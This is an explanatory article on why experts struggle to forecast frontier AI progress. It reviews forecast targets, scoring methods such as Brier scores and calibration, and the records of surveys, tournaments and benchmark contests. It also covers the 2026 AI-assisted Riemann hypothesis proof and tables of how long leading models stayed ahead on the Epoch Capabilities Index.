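# Why experts struggle to predict the progress of frontier AI models

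## What do experts try to predict about AI, and when is a forecast wrong?

AI forecasters predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, what will change once it can, and when. Most of their predictions concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance available at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Governments, companies and research funders plan around these forecasts, which have a mixed record. Many forecasters expected new capabilities later than they came, some expected them sooner, and forecasts of practical effects went wrong in different ways. How serious these errors are depends on what each forecaster was predicting and how uncertain they said they were.

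### Four targets

The narrowest forecasts predict a score on a benchmark by a certain date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, gives the example of whether some system will pass 90% by 2025 on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. Forecasters also often predict what value the best model will reach by a certain date on two other measures. The first is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR publishes these figures. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that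 the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

Other questions are about whether a specific event will happen. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Because a concrete milestone like this either happens or does not, it is easier to settle than most of what people want to know about AI, though specialists may need time to check the proof.

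Experts also try to predict a much vaguer target, the arrival of a broadly human-level system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that defined AGI as a commercially sold system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work". The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to Sarma and colleagues, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the estimate for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, was 69 years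 later, in 2116.

AI's effects on work and the economy need a separate forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so AI may well not take as long. Still, because there is a gap between these stages, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

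### Who makes the forecasts

Large surveys ask for forecasts from AI researchers, who know the technical work first-hand but tend to lack practice at forecasting. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, no AGI forecast had reached its predicted date, so nobody had a track record on that question.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects but usually no specialist knowledge of AI. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that superforecasters are not prophets, and that studies often use "superforecaster" to mean the pooled judgement of several skilled people. It is unclear whether their forecasting skill or the researchers' knowledge of AI matters more for predicting its progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) may help to answer this question through monthly surveys in which the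 Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine many people's predictions into a single forecast that changes with the news faster than an annual survey can. The platforms have done well on short-term, clearly defined questions. They are poorly suited to questions that won't be resolved for decades, particularly when people bet real money, because that money stays tied up until then.

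Trend modellers take a quantity that has grown steadily and extrapolate its growth. They often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for frontier models since 2010. Some modellers also estimate how much computation a human-level system would need. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, using the human brain as her reference point, and arrived at a median arrival date of around 2050.

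The leaders of AI laboratories see new models before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company's predictions and its spending can appear to confirm each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". A forecast that something "could" happen, with no probability attached, is almost impossible to mark wrong.

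### How a frontier model comes about

All of these people are trying to predict the output of a process with several stages. A frontier model starts as a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths. In pretraining, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

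Further training makes the model useful. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the rest. People can judge the outputs, and in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, the reward can depend on correctness. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

A finished model can also use more computation to answer a question by first writing out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". This often improves its answers to hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to this extra computation and to further training after pretraining, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

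The later stages also help explain the pace of releases. A developer can improve a model without repeating all of pretraining, and it can train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 44 major models from four companies in 2026 by 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve of the 44 had come out in the previous six weeks. But many such releases are variants. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, points out that one flagship often yields a family of cheaper or more specialised versions. In late September, he counted eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI.

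Commercial pressure also drives the frequent releases. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, told CNBC that developers are competing for customers' budgets and have to keep showing that they move as fast as their rivals; ITHome's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) relays the interview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the rush of launches that week in September was partly due to everyone being back from the summer holidays. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that release dates can also shape investors' expectations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers seem to reward novelty. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) covers data from Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to many different models, in which usage of a typical model peaks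 within four weeks of launch. Vercel's customers can switch models with little effort, so they probably switch faster than most.

### Probabilities, medians and settled questions

A careful forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes, and people then quote one or two points from it. The median is the point with half of the probability on each side. An interval is two points and the probability that the outcome falls between them. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for AGI among its experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This implies a 50% chance that AGI arrives between 2039 and 2065. If AGI arrived in 2037, it would be earlier than the median, but within the range of early dates to which the experts had given a 25% chance.

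The dates apply only if AGI comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate medians. A median is also only the middle of the panel's answers, and many experts gave answers far from it.

A question resolves when a known outcome settles it. A benchmark question can be settled by a score, but AGI has no such score, so the panel's organisers asked the experts to predict whether, and when, more than half of the panel would accept that AGI exists. Platforms have to set criteria that outsiders can verify. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' version of AGI narrower and easier to reach than what most people mean by the word, and that it makes the platforms' predicted dates earlier.

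### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some model will pass a certain test by December, and one does, the score is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. A forecaster who said 60% would score (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

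| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

For a sense of scale, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports scores on ForecastBench, a set of fairly easy questions about world events. The median forecasts of a group of superforecasters scored about 0.11 on average, and those of the general public about 0.145.

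The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The average score over many such events works out as

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. The second part remains unless the event is certain or impossible. On events with a true chance of 20%, a forecaster who says 20% every time will score 0.64 on one event in five and 0.04 on the others, for an average of 0.16. Even a perfect forecaster should therefore expect an occasional 0.64.

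For that reason, judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in five of the events a forecaster gives 20% should come true. Calibration is only part of skill. If 30% of the events on a list will happen, someone who gives each one 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) therefore pairs calibration with a second quality, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Specialists call this quality "resolution", a word they also use for settling a forecast question.

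### One surprise, or ten?

If a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 20% chance, about two should happen, and three or four would not be unusual. Five or more should happen only about 3% of the time, so a forecaster who sees that many has probably been setting the probabilities too low. Surprises start to suggest bias when several fall in the same direction, since one alone is weak evidence of a fault.

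Open Philanthropy (2023) published a test of this kind on Metaculus questions about AI, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. For each question, the analyst found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the true value fell. A value at the 90th percentile means that the forecasters had given only a 10% chance to anything higher. The percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the forecasts are unbiased, and bunched near the top if forecasters keep expecting too little progress. The spread looked even across all the questions, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors had cancelled out. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the results, but the cancellation is a good reason to test each kind of target separately.

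Such counting assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI often depend on the same few models. Suppose forecasters predict ten different benchmark scores for the end of December. In November one laboratory releases an unusually strong model, and all ten scores come in above the forecasters' medians. If the questions were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024, which would be strong evidence against the forecasts. If the one model decided all ten scores, the chance is 1 in 2, and the ten misses should count as one.

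Most real cases lie somewhere in between. A statistical rule of thumb is that when the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions provide about as much information on the forecaster's average error as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For ten questions with a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Nobody knows the right value of *r* for AI questions, and it probably varies by subject, since one strong model can raise ten benchmark scores in a month without changing employment figures.

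Errors can also be correlated across people. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so agreement among a hundred of them may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

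## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Few forecasts of AI capabilities are both precise enough to score and old enough that their predicted dates have passed. The longest record begins in 2016, when Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts emailed leading machine-learning researchers and 352 of them replied. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds and writing a high-school history essay. The researchers gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success.

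### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023, and they held up well. The researchers' median date for the history essay was 2023, and Alexander judged that AI managed it that year. Their median for poker good enough to win the World Series was 2019, when the program Pluribus beat players who included a World Series champion. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. The researchers were badly wrong only about Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would win by 2023 and it had not.

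His grading took much judgement. He counts six late milestones, but the dates in his table give eight if overdue ones count as late. He also lists two skills, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a 3D scene from video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey but not when he grades a later one. Still, a roughly even split is a good result for forecasts that looked up to seven years ahead. But the errors followed a pattern. Ajeya Cotra noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming more quickly.

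Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording. The 740 respondents, only 45 of whom had also answered in 2016, did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecast, and none came on time or late. Alexander found that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming that early.

Those nine misses amount to fewer than nine separate errors. Grace kept her original list of milestones, so the survey asked about three that AI had already reached. The researchers' median date for the poker milestone was 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Respondents may have assumed that they were misunderstanding a question about something AI could already do. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended, reached another five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Those five misses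 are closer to one error than to five, though it was a very large error about a system that was nearly ready for release.

Alexander suspects that the good showing in 2016 was partly luck. Someone with no detailed model of a problem may name a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty, whatever the current date. If moderately hard problems always seem about six years away, that guess will look accurate in 2016 and wrong in 2022. The data partly support this. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always named the same distance, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The 2016 respondents' median dates for human-level AI also differed by 77 years depending on the wording of the question. In 2022, the tasks researchers expected AI to master soonest had almost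 no relation to the ones it did master, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Exam scores from 2021 to 2023

Benchmark forecasts need less judgement to grade. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that models would reach by June 2022 on two benchmarks. These were MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which the best model then scored 44%, and MATH, a collection of problems from contests for strong high-school students. MATH's creators published it in January 2021, when the best model got about 7% right, and warned that scores were rising very slowly as models grew.

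The superforecasters expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. Steinhardt's own MATH forecast had been lower, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less. Specialist knowledge didn't help here and may have hurt, since the specialists had good technical reasons to think larger models alone would not solve the problems.

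Steinhardt forecast again in mid-2022, this time for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, according to Planned Obsolescence. Both were fairly near his median, about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. Two questions are too few to show that he had become good at forecasting, but he did better on the same benchmarks a year later, which suggests that he learned something from the first miss. The task had probably also become easier, because a model that already answers half of the problems has less room for a surprising gain.

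### Metaculus's record on AI

Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the crowd's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. The crowd beat the formula by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 on all questions, so it had skill on AI, but less than on other subjects.

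Open Philanthropy found similar results when it examined the 69 resolved questions from the Metaculus tournament. The questions asked for numbers, and the analyst used a score that gives zero to a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 on all of the site's numerical questions, and about 70% of its tournament forecasts beat the even spread. The lower average could mean that AI is unusually hard to predict, but the tournament's questions may just have been harder than most or attracted less careful forecasters, even with prize money on offer. The crowd did no worse on questions that resolved about two years after they closed than on those that resolved within a year.

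Some of Metaculus's best forecasters, together with AI safety specialists, did better on an earlier set of questions. On the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, they averaged 1.77 and showed no bias in either direction, although a bias could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

Forecasters in the larger tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. The benchmark error matters more for judging forecasts of AI, because the benchmark questions measured AI capabilities most directly. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which the analyst understood to run mostly numerical simulations rather than AI, and some of the top machines on the list lacked the graphics chips that AI relies on. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress.

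### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They predicted developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and argued with one another about their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that came about:

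| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did fairly well. They had given one outcome a 43.5% chance, so it was no surprise, and the two they had put at 21% and 25% were mild surprises. Only the result on the Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, greatly surprised them. The superforecasters had thought all four results unlikely. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.95 and the experts' is about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

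Both groups may have missed by even more on spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, which Cotra called a massive underestimate in 2023. The outcome won't be known until 2030, but the resources for a leading system already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A reader of the tournament's report, commenting on Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence, said that the experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. If spending continues as the trend suggests, the discussion will have made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

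The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So their low forecasts for AI don't seem to reflect a general habit of underrating new technology.

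Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, by about one standard deviation. But individuals were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

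### Forecasts for 2025

Around the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, surveyed people on what AI would achieve by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 413 respondents, while Epoch AI reports 421. The respondents were not typical experts. They came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table gives the median answer to each question.

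| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
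| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance of medium | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% chance of high | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of high | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy | Low | 65% chance of medium | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
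| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are the most accurate in the record so far. Respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of those whose SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high had argued that the laboratories were working hard to raise that score, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to improve. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI's analyst agreed with them and was puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%.

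The two accurate forecasts need qualification. On FrontierMath, OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey and claimed that it had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. The pooled median of 40% was right because it fell between the two. On RE-Bench, the outcome came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Two other leading models of the time had no score and might have done better, in which case the forecast was too low.

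Among the benchmarks, Cybench had the most clearly inaccurate forecasts. Some respondents who explained their answers said the tasks were hard, but they didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore depended partly on how companies would behave, which they predicted incorrectly.

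For the three risk ratings that resolved, the median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average, about 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time. The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where many forecasters doubted that models would offer real help to people without expertise. However, OpenAI rated its own models, so forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' capabilities.

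The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A December figure would have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the right baseline. Actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents greatly underestimated revenue even though they were unusually bullish about AI. They also overestimated public concern about it.

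Some respondents also gave an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of these intervals contained the final SWE-bench Verified score, 70% contained the Cybench score and only 58% contained the revenue figure. The average over the seven numerical questions was 77%. On most of the questions, then, respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well.

Cotra took part and finished third. Reviewing her answers on Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the o3 announcement came about a week after she registered her forecast. She expected revenue to reach about $17 billion and thinks the outdated baseline explains much of her error. Her mistakes were the opposite of those experts are usually accused of, which are underrating benchmark progress and overrating practical use. She says she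 made the usual mistakes in earlier years.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Research mathematics is a much harder test. In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, the latest of all 32 milestones. By 2022 the median was 2037. At the start of 2026, Cotra listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of the year, including writing a paper from scratch that was fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She expected about four of the five predictions to hold.

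The Millennium Prize Problems are harder still. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each one. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. As the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, this was a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October the company announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous problem on the Clay list. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude.

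The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that all the zeros of the function have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known set at the negative even integers. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

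A day later the people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched that statement, which rules out an easier claim under the same name. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separate programs checked the proof. Two of these programs have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

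*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his own checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumptions added. The checked proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

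Computers have confirmed that the Riemann proof is correct, but no human fully understands it yet, as the Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner James Maynard pointed out, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account. The blog thezvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

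UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays BBC reporting, notes that people have not verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as confidently as the Riemann hypothesis proof. It would be premature to count it as a second solved problem. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis no longer depends on OpenAI's proof of it, because it follows from the full hypothesis.

The accuracy of these forecasts depends on what counts as AI solving a problem. Alpöge chose the general approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. A forecasting question that counts substantial help from AI should resolve as yes. Judges could disagree about one that requires AI to work alone, and about Cotra's phrase "from scratch". The 2016 milestone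 appears to have been met about forty years before its median forecast, and the 2022 version about eleven years before, unless a strict judge objects to Alpöge's part in the work.

The chances that experts gave for a Millennium problem by 2040, such as the 81% and 30% in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, are harder to call wrong. Suppose that an expert gave a chance *P* that AI would solve a Millennium problem within the 15 years to 2040, and thought it equally likely to happen in any year if it hadn't happened yet. The chance for a single year is then

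1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/15).

This comes to about 10% if *P* is 81%, and a little over 2% if *P* is 30%. So an optimistic expert would have found a solution in 2026 surprising but not absurd, and a sceptical one very unlikely. Real forecasts probably gave more weight to later years, which would make a solution in 2026 more surprising to both.

Mathematicians who had followed the field were shocked too. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", even though OpenAI's announcement six weeks earlier had given everyone some warning.

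### Do the errors share a direction?

The surveys and tournaments line up as follows.

| Forecast | Forecasters | What came due | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 researchers | Milestones due by 2023 | Roughly even: language too late, games and robotics too early | Alexander |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Superforecasters on Hypermind | MATH and MMLU in June 2022 | Far too low (13% against 50%; 57% against 68%) | Planned Obsolescence |
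| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 740 researchers | Nine milestones reached by 2023 | All predicted too late | Alexander |
| Steinhardt's follow-up, 2022 | Steinhardt | MATH and MMLU in July 2023 | Close | Planned Obsolescence |
| Metaculus tournament, to June 2023 | Metaculus crowd | 69 numerical questions | Benchmarks too low; computing power and papers too high | Open Philanthropy |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | Four AI outcomes by mid-2025 | Too low, superforecasters more so | Forecasting Research Institute |
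| AI Digest survey for 2025 | About 400 people, many working in AI | Ten questions that resolved | Benchmarks mostly close; revenue too low; public concern too high | Epoch AI |

Forecasters who answered before ChatGPT came out mostly underestimated progress in language, exams and mathematics. Four different groups made this error, including researchers and superforecasters, so it wasn't peculiar to one panel. However, their forecasts are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they covered overlapping periods and the same few advances in language models settled many of them. The 2016 researchers overestimated progress in robots and games.

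The later benchmark forecasts show no such bias. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, and Steinhardt's improvement and Cotra's change from too cautious to too bullish are some evidence for that. But the AI Digest's respondents were different people from the superforecasters of 2022. They followed AI closely, expected fast progress and had to forecast only a year ahead, so they might have done well in 2021 too. A panel that answers the same kinds of questions every year would distinguish between these explanations.

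Simply expecting faster progress on everything would not have made the forecasts more accurate either. Among the AI Digest's respondents, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance. AI Futures Project staff, who tend to expect rapid progress, ranked high, with three of them in 10th, 16th and 41st place. But their least accurate forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted more progress than occurred.

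These results count against the general claim that experts can't predict AI. The errors in the 2016 researchers' dates were roughly balanced between too early and too late. Metaculus forecasters did better than chance, participants in the 2022 tournament clearly beat the public, and the AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks and sensibly unsure about them. The serious failures were on sudden jumps: MATH in 2022, ChatGPT later that year, the Olympiad gold in 2025 and now the Riemann proof.

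On the 38 questions from 2022, the participants' median forecast was much better than most of the individual ones, but it still did not beat a rule that simply extended the trend.

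## Do frequent model releases make prediction harder?

How often companies release models is separate from how fast the models improve. A company could deliver a year's improvement in one large step or in ten small ones, and forecasters would face different problems in each case. Many people confuse the two when they blame forecasters' surprises on frequent releases, arguing that new models come out so often that a forecast is out of date before anyone can use it.

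### How long a leading model stays ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a simple way to count how often the leading model changes. Epoch AI set the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table lists every model since GPT-4 that outscored all earlier ones, with scores and dates from Epoch AI's analysis of the trend.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Days in the lead |
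|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
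| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
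| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | Still first in early August |

GPT-4 led for almost a year. Later leaders have stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks, and none for much more than three months. (Epoch AI's separate analysis puts o1's lead at 98 days, apparently because it dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier.) The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the figures as a sign of fiercer competition, though they also show how far ahead of its rivals GPT-4 was at launch.

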